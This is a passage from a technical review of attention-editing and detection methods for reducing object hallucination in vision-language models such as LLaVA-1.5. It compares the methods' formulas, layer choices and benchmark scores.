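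Entropy also misses errors that the model makes with confidence. Lei and colleagues show an example in which the caption names a plane that is not in the image, but the entropy stays below the threshold, so the edit never starts.

On LLaVA-1.5, with captions of at most 128 tokens, the attention edit alone lowered CHAIR_S from 56.6 to 43.6, and adding the subtraction lowered it to 39.6. Lei and colleagues report no F1 or recall for captions, so the edit may also have removed mentions of real objects. On POPE questions about images from another dataset, A-OKVQA, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 77.1% with the attention edit and to 83.7% with both parts. The subtraction accounts for about three quarters of the gain on POPE, although they describe it as optional. They found a coefficient of 3 worked best in a test on A-OKVQA, which makes their subtraction far stronger than PAI's, which uses 1.1.

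The improvement in captions is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' test, in which a related edit after layer 18 had no useful effect. The two edits use different formulas, and Lei and colleagues don't list the start layer they used for captions. But the start layers in their published comparison range from 25 to 30, well above the middle band.

The paper also has a proof that the edit is the smallest change to the attention weights that raises relevance by a given amount. But the formula in the proof adds a fixed multiple of the relevance weight to each logit, while the actual edit also multiplies that amount by $|A_j|$. The proof would cover the edit only if all the image logits had the same size.

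### Comparing each layer with the ones before it

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind AD-HH) report a problem with editing every layer in the same way. When they switched off the 15% of heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B that attended least to the image, the captions had fewer false objects, but they became shorter and F1 fell. The researchers suspected that such heads may be working properly in a good layer, and that a method should find the faulty layers before editing.

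Their method, D-LEAF, does this while the model runs. For each image token, it takes the highest attention weight from any head in the layer. It then converts these maximums into probabilities and calculates their entropy. High entropy means no part of the image stands out. The method stores the lowest entropy from any layer so far and treats a layer as faulty if its entropy is higher than that.

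In a faulty layer, D-LEAF ranks the heads by image attention share and corrects the lowest three to five. It mixes their attention to the image with that of the best head in the same layer:

$$A_h \;\leftarrow\; \gamma A_{\text{best}} + (1-\gamma)A_h .$$

The mixing share $\gamma$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.8$, if the best head gives 0.30 of its attention to an image token showing a dog and a weak head gives it 0.05, the weak head's new value is 0.25.

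The rule for finding faulty layers is not very selective, because it spares a layer only if its entropy is lower than that of every earlier layer. If the entropies of 32 layers came in random order, about four layers on average would set a new low, and the method would correct the other 28. The result also depends on the order of the layers. If layer 0 had very low entropy, every later layer would count as faulty, even if all of them were working well.

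It is also unclear whether entropy is the signal that works. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared entropy with the sum of the same maximum values and with mixtures of the two. One setting reached a CHAIR_S of 20.6 on LLaVA, while the rest scored 32 or 33. The text attributes this best result to entropy alone, but the printed formula gives entropy a weight of zero in that setting, so either the formula or the conclusion must be reversed. The same setting had a lower F1 on Shikra than the others, at 62.5 against about 67.

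D-LEAF can also run with a layer prior, which means that a researcher limits the correction to certain layers in advance. This table compares the two versions. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and F1, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Unedited | Without a layer prior | With a layer prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.1 / 77.2 | 26.2 / 74.3 | 23.4 / 74.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.0 / 69.6 | 14.6 / 66.5 | 11.6 / 66.1 |
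| InstructBLIP | 48.1 / 73.9 | 22.4 / 70.7 | 22.3 / 70.1 |

The prior lowers CHAIR_S by about 3 points on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and makes no difference on InstructBLIP, a 2023 model that, like MiniGPT-4, has a Q-Former and 32 image tokens. Given the spread between runs, only the difference on MiniGPT-4 is clearly more than chance. Most of the edit's reduction in CHAIR_S therefore doesn't depend on choosing layers by hand, which is good evidence for the adaptive view. But the paper's main results for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 use the prior, and F1 falls by 2 to 4 points with or without it.

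### One layer, and almost any layer

Another way to avoid choosing layers is to find an edit for which the layer hardly matters. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim this for the method in *ONLY*, which leaves the model's own attention unchanged. The method runs one extra attention step in a single layer to get a second prediction that relies more on text, then compares it with the original prediction.

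In the chosen layer, ONLY calculates the entropy of each head's attention over the text tokens and over the image tokens, and divides the first by the second. It switches off the heads whose ratio is below the layer's average. It then adds the output of the remaining heads to the vector near the end of the decoder, which gives a second set of word scores. If $f$ is the normal set and $\tilde f$ the second, the final scores are

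$$f + 3\tilde f \quad\text{if the two sets of probabilities nearly agree,} \qquad 2f - \tilde f \quad\text{if they do not.}$$

The second case is ordinary contrastive decoding, and the first reinforces a prediction that both versions share.

Wan and colleagues repeated the test on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions with each of the 32 layers in turn, apparently on LLaVA-1.5-7B. F1 ranged from 84.6% (layers 16 and 30) to 85.4% (layer 0), compared with 81.3% without the method. With this many questions, the margin of error for one score is about 0.7 points, nearly as large as that range. The test therefore shows that any layer works about equally well on POPE, but not that layer 0 is better than the others.

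The researchers credit this robustness to how the method picks heads. But the formula for the ratio applies softmax to the attention weights a second time, which makes nearly all heads look alike. Over LLaVA's 576 image tokens, a head's entropy would be 6.356 if it spread its attention evenly and 6.354 if it put all its attention on one token. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried ranking heads by a similar entropy and dropped it because the averages for real and false objects differed only after the fifth decimal place.

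A simpler explanation is that much of the gain comes from sharpening the model's probabilities rather than from the layer. When the two predictions nearly agree, $f + 3\tilde f$ is close to $4f$. Multiplying all the scores by 4 makes the most likely word much more likely, turning 70% for yes and 30% for no into 97% and 3%. Wan and colleagues drew each word at random from the model's probabilities, as in Qian and colleagues' POPE tests, so part of the gain may come from preventing random mistakes.

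Their tests partly support this. On POPE's random split, F1 rose from 83.4% to 89.1% with the full method but only to 87.2% without the term $3\tilde f$. LLaVA's paper reports 87.3% on this split without any edit, and 84.2% on the adversarial split, where ONLY reached 81.1%.

Wan and colleagues also tried changing attention weights directly to produce the second prediction. They set the image weights to zero, added noise to them, or doubled the text weights. These versions had an F1 of 84.8% to 85.0% on POPE, against 85.4% for ONLY. On captions of at most 64 tokens, their CHAIR_S was 21.2 to 22.1, against 20.0 for ONLY. Wan and colleagues call the direct changes suboptimal, but the gap on captions is only about 6 to 10 captions out of 500. The changes were also used only to produce a prediction for comparison, so the results aren't evidence against editing the attention that produces the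 answer.

ONLY's effect on longer captions is small. With a limit of 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIR_S from 55.0 to 49.8 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57.0 to 52.2 on InstructBLIP. When Lei and colleagues ran it themselves, LLaVA's score fell from 56.6 to 48.4, but InstructBLIP's rose from 54.2 to 55.8.

### An edit for every layer

Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) edit every attention layer, so they don't have to choose among them. Their method, ACG, is described in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*. It makes the comparison used in contrastive decoding inside each attention layer instead of on the final scores, and it needs only a single run.

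For the newest token, each layer calculates its normal attention output $O$. The method then sets the image tokens' logits to minus infinity and applies softmax again, which gives an output $T$ that draws only on text tokens. The difference $O - T$ represents what the image adds. In the simplest version, the method multiplies this difference by a guidance scale $\gamma$ and adds the result to the normal output.

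For a single head, this is equivalent to a simple attention edit. Let $s$ be the head's image attention share and $I$ the average of the image tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention. Then $O = sI + (1-s)T$, and

$$O + \gamma(O - T) = (1+\gamma)s\,I + \bigl[1 - (1+\gamma)s\bigr]T .$$

The edit multiplies the image share by $1+\gamma$ and subtracts the increase from the text's share. With $\gamma = 2.4$, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, an image share of 0.20 becomes 0.68. If the original image share is above 0.29, the text gets a negative weight, which ordinary attention cannot produce.

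Jo and colleagues add a correction because $T$ isn't a true text-only output. Earlier layers have already passed information from the image into the text tokens. The correction removes the part of $O - T$ that points in the same direction as $T$. If the method does this head by head, all of $T$ drops out of the difference, leaving

$$O + \gamma s\,I_{\perp} ,$$

where $I_{\perp}$ is the part of $I$ at right angles to $T$. The finished method therefore no longer subtracts the text, but strengthens whatever the image contributes in a different direction. This made a clear difference on LLaVA-1.5. At about the same F1 of 74, CHAIR_S was 21.0 with the correction and 30.4 without it.

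Like VisFlow, ACG has the same effect whatever the logits' values. With captions of at most 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIR_S from 56.2 to 21.0 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.0 to 10.8 on MiniGPT-4. F1 on MiniGPT-4 also fell, from 69.8 to 68.0. On POPE's random split, LLaVA's precision rose from 90% to 96% while its recall fell from 89% to 80%, so the edited model gave fewer false yeses but missed more objects that were present.

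PAI scored 25.6 on LLaVA-1.5 in this comparison, with a slightly higher F1 than ACG. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, which used the same model and caption limit, PAI scored 54.0, hardly better than no edit. They ran PAI with its default settings, which may be the weak settings in its example commands. Most of their method's large lead may therefore be due to PAI being untuned.

Jo and colleagues also tested blocks of eight layers on LLaVA-1.5. They tried several guidance scales for each block and reported some of the results:

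| Layers edited | $\gamma$ | CHAIR_I | F1 | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 74.4 | 72 |
| 0–7 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 77.5 | 78 |
| 0–7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 69.8 | 68 |
| 8–15 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 74.8 | 79 |
| 8–15 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 56.6 | 46 |
| 16–23 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 73.4 | 92 |
| 24–31 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 75.7 | 91 |

Editing the earliest layers reduces false objects at a small scale and keeps F1 high, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' own test of layers 0 to 4. Layers 8 to 15 do badly here, even though they lie wholly inside Jiang and colleagues' middle band. They need a scale of 8 to reduce false objects to the same level, which cuts F1 to 56.6 and the captions to 46 words or tokens.

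It is uncertain how much editing the later blocks helps, because the paper gives two CHAIR_I scores for unedited LLaVA: 18.3 in the main comparison and 12.1 in a test that adds noise to the images. Editing layers 8 to 15 gives 11.1, which is hardly an improvement on 12.1.

### The settings that remain

None of the four methods works without hand-set numbers:

| Method | Choice of layers | Other settings | Changes between models |
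|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware Attention Intervention | start layer | entropy threshold, subtraction coefficient | grid search; values for each model not listed |
| D-LEAF | optional layer prior | heads per layer (3–5), mixing share (0.7–0.9) | set within these ranges |
| ONLY | one layer (layer 0) | two weights for combining scores (3 and 1), cut-off for unlikely words (0.1), agreement threshold | agreement threshold 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.4 for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL |
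| ACG | none | guidance scale | 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.4 for Qwen-VL, 0.3 for MiniGPT-4 |

ACG comes closest to removing the choice of layers, but its strength setting varies eightfold between models and, much like PAI's, has a narrow usable range. On LLaVA-1.5, F1 drops sharply above 2.4 and the captions become too short, so the recommended setting is right at the edge of the usable range. Jo and colleagues lowered the strength to 2.0 for three other tests on the same model to get more stable behaviour. They also used 2.0 for both sizes of the newer LLaVA-NeXT, where ACG helped less. CHAIR_S fell from 31.2 to 25.2 on the 7B version and from 33.8 to 31.0 on the 13B version, and F1 rose on both.

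ONLY changes just one number between models, but it also has the smallest effect on captions. D-LEAF works with a wide range of settings on LLaVA, but on InstructBLIP, correcting more heads sharply lowers F1 and makes captions much shorter, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues link to that model's 32 image tokens.

Context-aware Attention Intervention depends most on tuning. Lei and colleagues tried start layers from 25 to 30 and three entropy thresholds on the random split of POPE's A-OKVQA questions, and got the best result with layer 27 and a threshold of 0.1. The zipper example uses layer 26 and a threshold of 0.2, so the settings also vary between tests. Their main results include the same A-OKVQA split, so its score probably benefits from the tuning.

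The paper also proposes rules to replace the search. The start layer would be 85% of the way through the decoder, which is layer 27 in a 32-layer model. The entropy threshold would be the average entropy of the words written so far plus half a standard deviation, so it would adjust to each answer without labelled data. These rules would remove most of the hand-tuning, but the paper reports no results with them.

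The paper does test a much newer model, Qwen3.5-4B from 2026, and the test shows another limit of such rules. Only every fourth layer calculates ordinary attention weights. The rest use gated linear attention, which has no weights between pairs of tokens to edit. Lei and colleagues therefore edited only the deepest layers with ordinary attention. With a single configuration for both captions and MME, CHAIR_S fell from 36.2 to 29.8 for captions of at most 128 tokens, a drop close to the margin of error for independent samples. When they adapted the edit to the other layers, CHAIR_S fell only to 35.0 and CHAIR_I rose from 12.6 to 14.4.

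## The view that the amount of visual attention is the wrong target

PAI, the middle-band edit and ACG all assume that more attention to the image reduces false objects. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reject the usual reason for this assumption, which is that models name false objects because they attend too little to the image. If a model attends to the image just as much when it names a false object as when it names a real one, a lack of attention can't explain the false objects, whatever the layer.

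### A gap that reverses

The best evidence for the usual view comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that real objects had more image attention than false ones in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues examined the same layers. They used CHAIR to sort the objects in captions of 5,000 COCO images into real and false, and averaged each object word's attention to its 20 most attended image tokens. Over whole captions, real objects again had more attention. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, false objects had at least as much attention as real ones at most positions.

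Both results can be true because image attention falls as the caption gets longer and false objects tend to come later. The average for false objects therefore includes many late words, which have little image attention whether they are right or wrong. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell gives the number of object words and their average image attention share:

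| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Whole caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 800 words, 0.20 | 200 words, 0.10 | 0.18 |
| False objects | 20 words, 0.22 | 80 words, 0.12 | 0.14 |

The false objects get more attention than the real ones in both parts of the caption but less overall, because 80% of them come late, where attention is lower, compared with 20% of the real ones.

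Repetition distorts the comparison too. Captions often mention a real object several times, while most false objects appear only once, and the first mention of an object gets more image attention than later ones. Suppose a late word in the example has a share of 0.13 if it is a first mention and 0.08 if it is a repeat, for real and false objects alike. If first mentions make up 40% of the late words for real objects and 80% for false objects, the averages are 0.10 and 0.12. The higher average for false objects in the late column then comes entirely from the difference in repetition. In the actual data, the difference in attention also largely disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position.

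This is a strong reason to distrust averages over whole captions, but it doesn't fully refute Jiang and colleagues' result. They summed attention over all 576 image tokens, whereas the new measure counts only the top 20. A false object could have as much attention on its top 20 tokens as a real one and still have less on the image as a whole.

The analysis also leaves open whether falling image attention helps cause the errors that appear late in a caption. As a caption gets longer, image attention falls and errors become more common. If the fall contributes to the errors, comparing only words at the same position hides part of the effect. However, attention presumably varies among first mentions at the same position too, yet it is nearly equal for real and false objects, which is evidence against a causal role. An edit that starts only late in the caption would test this more directly.

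### Three more comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects, without matching the words by position, and found it equal. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images and measured attention in layers 20 to 27, where they found it peaked. In their supplement, they repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B, with a separate range of layers for each model. They report no statistically significant difference on any of these models, but they don't name the test they used.

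The missing control for position probably matters less in these layers than in the middle band, because Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention in the last ten layers stays fairly steady throughout the caption. They also found that false objects sometimes get more of this attention than real ones.

The choice of layers is a bigger problem for using this result against the middle-band edit. Wang and colleagues call the model's last layer 32, so they evidently count from 1. Counting from 0, their band is layers 19 to 26, the same stage that Jiang and colleagues call semantic refinement. This stage is directly above the layers where Jiang and colleagues measured their gap, so both results could be right. Their boost also had no useful effect in layers 19 to 26. Equal attention in those layers is consistent with that failure and is not evidence against an edit in layers 5 to 18.

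Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, compared 1,000 faithful samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 hallucinated ones. They averaged image attention over every head in every layer, once for the latest position and once for the last 32 text positions. The two groups largely overlapped both times. Yu and colleagues report no significant reduction in attention for the hallucinated samples, but they don't name a statistical test. Two groups can overlap a great deal and still differ, as they do at the AUROC of 0.74 that Jiang and colleagues' attention sum reached. An average over all the layers would also dilute a gap that exists only in some of them.

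Attention to the system prompt separated the two groups much better, with an AUROC of 0.82, but Yu and colleagues calculated the two scores differently. They weighted each head's attention to the system prompt by how well that head separated the samples in the same analysis, and used a plain average for attention to the image. Image attention might have done better with the same weighting.

*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traces one wrong answer through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. When asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58, although the right answer was no. "Yes" became more probable than "no" in the middle layers, while attention to the image was high. That attention then peaked at the layer where "yes" was most probable.

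Cao and colleagues also tested questions from the hallucination part of MME that the model had answered wrongly. The answer read off at the layer with the most image attention was right only 7.7% of the time. This is less surprising given that the questions were all ones the model got wrong, since many layers would probably favour the wrong answer. The same measurement on correctly answered questions would show whether high attention is any more common when the model is wrong.

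### What the attention lands on

If a model attends to the image enough when it names a false object, something else must cause the error. Wang and colleagues think the problem is that the attended parts of the picture don't support the word. They applied the logit lens to the most attended image tokens, which produced word fragments such as "suit" and "lug" for a real suitcase but nothing that matched for a cell phone that wasn't there.

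This mismatch works fairly well as a detector. On LLaVA-1.5-7B its F1 was 0.79, against 0.68 for Jiang and colleagues' attention sum in the same comparison. On Qwen2-VL-7B its F1 was lower, at 0.70, because the logit lens gave readable words only in that model's last one or two layers.

Wang and colleagues then covered the most attended patches and had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the picture again. About two thirds of the false objects disappeared. The researchers attribute these to ambiguous parts of the picture, such as folds in clothing that led the model to mention a handbag. The other third stayed in the caption, while the model's attention moved to another part of the picture. A typical example is a microwave in a kitchen, which the model apparently names because kitchens usually have one. Some of the objects that disappeared might have done so anyway, since covering any part of a picture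 can change the whole caption. Covering the same number of random patches would show how many objects disappear for that reason.

EAZY, a method that Che, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on a similar test. It finds the image tokens that an object word attends to most and sets them to zero. If the object then disappears from the answer, EAZY counts it as false. According to the comparison in *HaloProbe*, this test was right 78.8% of the time on 200 images that tend to provoke hallucinations. EAZY also sets misleading tokens to zero while the model writes, which gave a CHAIR_S of 38.8 on LLaVA-1.5 and 26.6 on Shikra, where the unedited models score around 50. This evidence is a problem for methods that boost every image token, because if a few misleading tokens produce the false object, the boost strengthens them too.

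Cao and colleagues focus on how unevenly attention is spread over the picture. They arrange the image tokens in their original grid and calculate

$$E = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \Delta * A_h \rVert_F ,$$

where $A_h$ is the grid of head $h$'s attention weights. In the usual version, $\Delta$ adds up the weights of a token's four neighbours and subtracts four times the token's own weight. If a token has a weight of 0.05 and its neighbours have 0.01 each, the result is −0.16. If they all have 0.05, the result is 0. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared results. A high $E$ therefore indicates sharp jumps in attention from one patch to the next.

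In the cricket example, $E$ peaked at a middle layer, where the wrong answer's score was already rising. It was lowest at a later layer, the only one around that depth where the right answer scored higher. On the MME questions the model got wrong, the layer with the lowest $E$ gave the right answer 43% of the time. However, $E$ still depends on the amount of attention, because doubling every image weight doubles $E$. The paper's theoretical argument avoids this by fixing the total image attention at 1, but the formula above doesn't.

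### Missed objects and invented ones

Boosting attention can have a different effect on each kind of error. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish omission, where a model leaves out an object in the picture, from fabrication, where it invents one. They argue that models often omit objects they have found. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B said there was no spoon in the picture, although the heads that usually locate objects were attending to it. In an example of fabrication, the model took part of a toilet as evidence of a sink, probably because the two often appear together in training images.

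Si and colleagues then split the image tokens into those with high and low attention in the locating heads, and boosted each group separately. Boosting the high-attention tokens made the model answer more often that the object was present, while boosting the low-attention tokens made it answer more often that the object was absent. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was in the picture, and whether or not the model's original answer had been right.

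On yes-or-no questions, then, a boost may mainly shift the model towards one answer. This would correct some errors and cause others, and the net result would depend on the mix of questions. PAI's formula could shift answers in either direction, since it sharpens attention in some heads and flattens it in others. That might help explain why PAI gained so little on POPE, though this is inferred from the formula, not measured. The finding is harder to apply to captions, where the model chooses which objects to mention.

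Si and colleagues' method still boosts attention, but in a place that depends on the picture. They observed that the high-attention tokens usually cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. Their method takes the top quarter of the image tokens (144 of LLaVA's 576), finds their centre, and boosts a square of the same size around it. The square covers the high-attention tokens if they are clustered, which favours a yes, but mostly covers low-attention tokens between them if they are scattered, which favours a no. The method would presumably fail on a picture with two spoons at opposite edges, because the square would cover neither.

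### What equal attention does not rule out

Attention can help to tell real objects from false ones even if both get the same amount on average. The HaloProbe detector is a small neural network that receives two attention measurements for each head, its average on the top 20 image tokens and how evenly it spreads over them. It receives them for the object word and again for the next decoding step, along with the model's confidence and the word's position and repetition. To find out what each group of inputs adds, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced it with random noise. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

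| Inputs to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| all | 0.935 |
| all except attention | 0.828 |
| all except position, repetition and first mention | 0.921 |
| only position, repetition and first mention | 0.817 |

Removing attention does by far the most damage. Zohrabi and colleagues conclude that image attention is informative and that averaging it over heads and layers hides the information. But a detector that uses only position and repetition in the caption reaches 0.817, higher than the 0.74 that Jiang and colleagues got by summing attention across the middle layers. The two results come from different captions, but such a detector may find false objects better than summed attention does.

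The detector also performs poorly on unusual cases. The researchers tested it on false objects that came early in the caption (tokens 10 to 30) and real objects that came late (tokens 110 to 130). Its average accuracy was 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

An edit can also correct an error without reversing its cause. Extra attention to the image may add enough correct information to outweigh a misleading association in the text, even if the original amount of attention was normal. The comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this. It includes PAI, which boosts exactly the quantity that they consider irrelevant. These are the CHAIR_S scores:

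| Model | Unedited | PAI | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| Shikra | 58.4 | 37.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

On three of the four models, the new method's lead over PAI is well within the margin of error for independent samples. The lead is slightly larger on Shikra, but Jiang and colleagues' edit scored 32.8 there, almost the same as the new method.

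Yu and colleagues reject the amount of image attention as an explanation for hallucination, but their method, Fox, still edits attention. In each of layers 2 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5, Fox selects the 45% of heads that best combine strong attention to the system prompt with scattered attention to the image. It subtracts a large constant from those heads' logits, then combines the resulting word scores with those of a normal run. They chose these layers because edits there worked best, although scattered attention distinguished hallucinated samples most clearly in deeper layers.

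In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same constant from all of a head's logits would not change its attention weights. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on rounding for the effect. In a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 10,000 are 8 apart, so subtracting 10,000 from logits of 2.3 and 1.1 gives −10,000 for both, and the two tokens get equal weight. If all the logits in a head rounded to the same value, its attention would spread evenly over the sequence, and most of it would go to LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Fox may therefore reduce hallucination partly by raising image attention after all.

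With nucleus sampling, Fox lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6 to 46.4 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.0 to 42.4 on InstructBLIP. On Shikra the score fell only from 56.4 to 52.0, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Correcting the output instead

Wang and colleagues built a method on their analysis that covers the image patches with the most attention for a suspected false object and has the model write the caption again. If the object is still there, the method replaces the model's word scores with the logit-lens reading of the most attended patch. The first step alone lowered CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 49.8 to 34.2, and both steps together lowered it to 26.8. In one sample caption, a false microwave became a ventilation system. In another, "two benches" became "two Hinweis signs" ("Hinweis" is German for "notice"), which shows the risk of putting logit-lens readings directly into the text.

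LaSCD, from Cao and colleagues, adjusts the word scores and leaves attention unchanged. It multiplies the final scores by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the scores at the layer where $E$ is highest. For captions, it also adds a share of the scores from the layer where $E$ is lowest. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 50.0 to 40.6, while recall and caption length hardly changed. Selecting layers by the amount of image attention instead gave 48.0, which supports Cao and colleagues' claim that $E$ is the better way to choose layers. But using layer 20 every time gave 45.4, and the difference from 40.6 could be due to chance if the samples are independent.

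HaloProbe departs furthest from attention editing because it uses its detector to evaluate captions from outside the model. Zohrabi and colleagues prefer this approach partly because attention edits made captions more repetitive in their tests.

They designed the detector in two parts so that it wouldn't simply learn that late objects are usually false. The main network trains on data in which real and false objects are equally common at each position and repetition count, so it has to rely on attention and confidence. It gives a probability $f$ that the object is real. A second, very simple network estimates the same probability, $g$, from position and repetition alone. The detector combines them:

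$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)} .$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.6, slightly in favour of a real object. If the object comes early and $g$ is 0.95, the combined probability is 0.97. If the object comes late, with a single mention, and $g$ is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.39, and the detector counts the object as false.

Zohrabi and colleagues use these judgements in two ways. In the first, the model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens, the detector counts the real and false objects in each, and the model continues from the best one. In the second, the model finishes its caption as usual, the detector marks the objects it considers false, and GPT-5 rewrites the caption without them. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and F1, before and after. The baseline is greedy decoding for the rewriting and ordinary beam search for the selection:

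| Model (7B or 8B) | GPT-5 rewriting | Selection while writing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 / 75.1 → 17.6 / 75.2 | 52.0 / 74.6 → 25.2 / 76.1 |
| Shikra | 53.0 / 72.4 → 15.6 / 73.4 | 44.2 / 74.5 → 19.6 / 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 / 69.4 → 11.8 / 70.3 | 31.6 / 69.2 → 10.3 / 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 / 74.6 → 12.2 / 74.6 | 25.8 / 74.9 → 15.6 / 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 / 74.5 → 16.6 / 75.7 | 34.6 / 73.7 → 15.0 / 74.0 |

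These are large drops with almost no loss of F1, and the results include two models from 2025. The selection is the fairer comparison with attention edits because it uses only the original model and the detector, though it generates about five times as much text. The rewriting depends on GPT-5, and the captions read well partly because GPT-5 is a far stronger model than LLaVA-1.5. The published prompt gives GPT-5 the marked caption but no image, so a smaller language model might edit the captions just as well. The rewriting also removes some real objects, and on LLaVA-1.5 the estimated recall falls from about 67% to 62%.

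The researchers trained the detector on 2,500 COCO images with labels from CHAIR and then measured CHAIR on 500 other COCO images, so the detector has the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels that the test uses. Like a search for hallucination heads, the detector would need new labelled captions for other kinds of image.

Attention also contributes much less to these results than to the detection scores. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 with some of the detector's inputs removed, using the selection method and two versions of the rewriting. The average CHAIR_S was 19.4 with the full detector, 22.0 without attention and 36.1 without position and repetition. For the selection method alone, attention lowered the score only from 26.4 to 25.2. A rule that deletes objects mentioned only once, late in the caption, might therefore achieve much of the improvement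 and would be a useful baseline for any method said to need the model's attention.

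## Do the chosen layers carry over to other models?

Researchers disagree about which layers to edit even in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that nearly all of them use. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) changes only layers 11 to 14, while *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026) changes every layer. So if a choice of layers fails on a second model, that model may work differently, or those layers may have been no better than others in the first model.

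### Ten choices for one model

This table gives the layers that ten methods edit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or the layers with the best results where a paper tried several ranges. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so a boundary may be off by one.

| Source | Layers | What the method changes | Test behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PAI) | 2 to last | image logits | captions |
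| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18 | image logits | captions |
| Xu and colleagues (SADI) | 5–18 | image logits | captions |
| *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* | 5 to last | image logits | captions |
| Jo and colleagues (ACG) | all | attention output | captions |
| Lei and colleagues | 27 to last | image logits, when the prediction is uncertain | yes-or-no questions |
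| Xie and colleagues | all | attention weights | none, as the method has no band |
| Wan and colleagues (ONLY) | 0 | a second prediction, for comparison | yes-or-no questions |
| Wu and colleagues | 11–14 | feed-forward outputs | captions |
| Akl and colleagues (HIME) | 20 to last | feed-forward weights | captions |

No layer appears in all ten rows, but only the first four rows are directly comparable. Those methods all add something to the image logits and were all evaluated by counting false objects in long captions. Lei and colleagues also use PAI's formula, but they chose their start layer using yes-or-no questions. The last three methods don't change the model's own attention weights. Changing the feed-forward network may help at different layers than adding attention to the image does, so those rows don't contradict the first four.

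The layers inside any given band may not be alike. Xie and colleagues found that models attend to the relevant part of the picture only in certain layers, with large differences even between neighbouring ones, while attention sinks receive high attention in most layers. Their method uses this difference to choose image tokens instead of layers. In each layer, it marks the tokens whose attention exceeds a multiple of the layer's average. It then counts how many times each token is marked in one layer but not in the layer before. A token marked in layers 8, 9 and 15 gets a count of 2, while a sink marked in every layer from 2 onwards gets a count of 1. The method then increases attention to the tokens with high counts, in half the heads of every layer.

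This should adapt to a new model better than a fixed band of layers, because the counts come from the model. But the researcher still has to set the threshold and the strength, and a sink that appeared in some layers and not others would count as relevant.

### The same ranges on four models

The most direct test of whether layers carry over is in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*. Its method, AFIP, pools the attention heads much as Jiang and colleagues' edit does. For image token $i$ in head $h$, the edit is

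$$S^{(h)}_i \;\leftarrow\; S^{(h)}_i + m_i - \alpha v_i + \gamma\, c^{(h)}_i .$$

Here $m_i$ is the pooled size of the token's logits in the heads that respond most strongly to the image, and $v_i$ is their variance, so a token gets a smaller boost if its logits vary more across those heads. The last term, $c^{(h)}_i$, is the logit that the same image token had a few words earlier. AFIP takes it from whichever of the last eight text tokens the head now attends to most. A gate skips the edit in any head whose highest text logit exceeds its highest image logit by more than a set amount.

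The researchers applied this edit to five ranges of layers. Their text mentions five models, but the results cover only four. These are the CHAIR_S scores:

| Layers edited | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.4 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| 0–5 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| 18–32 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 23.6 |
| 0–32 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| 5–18 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
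| 5–32 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 |

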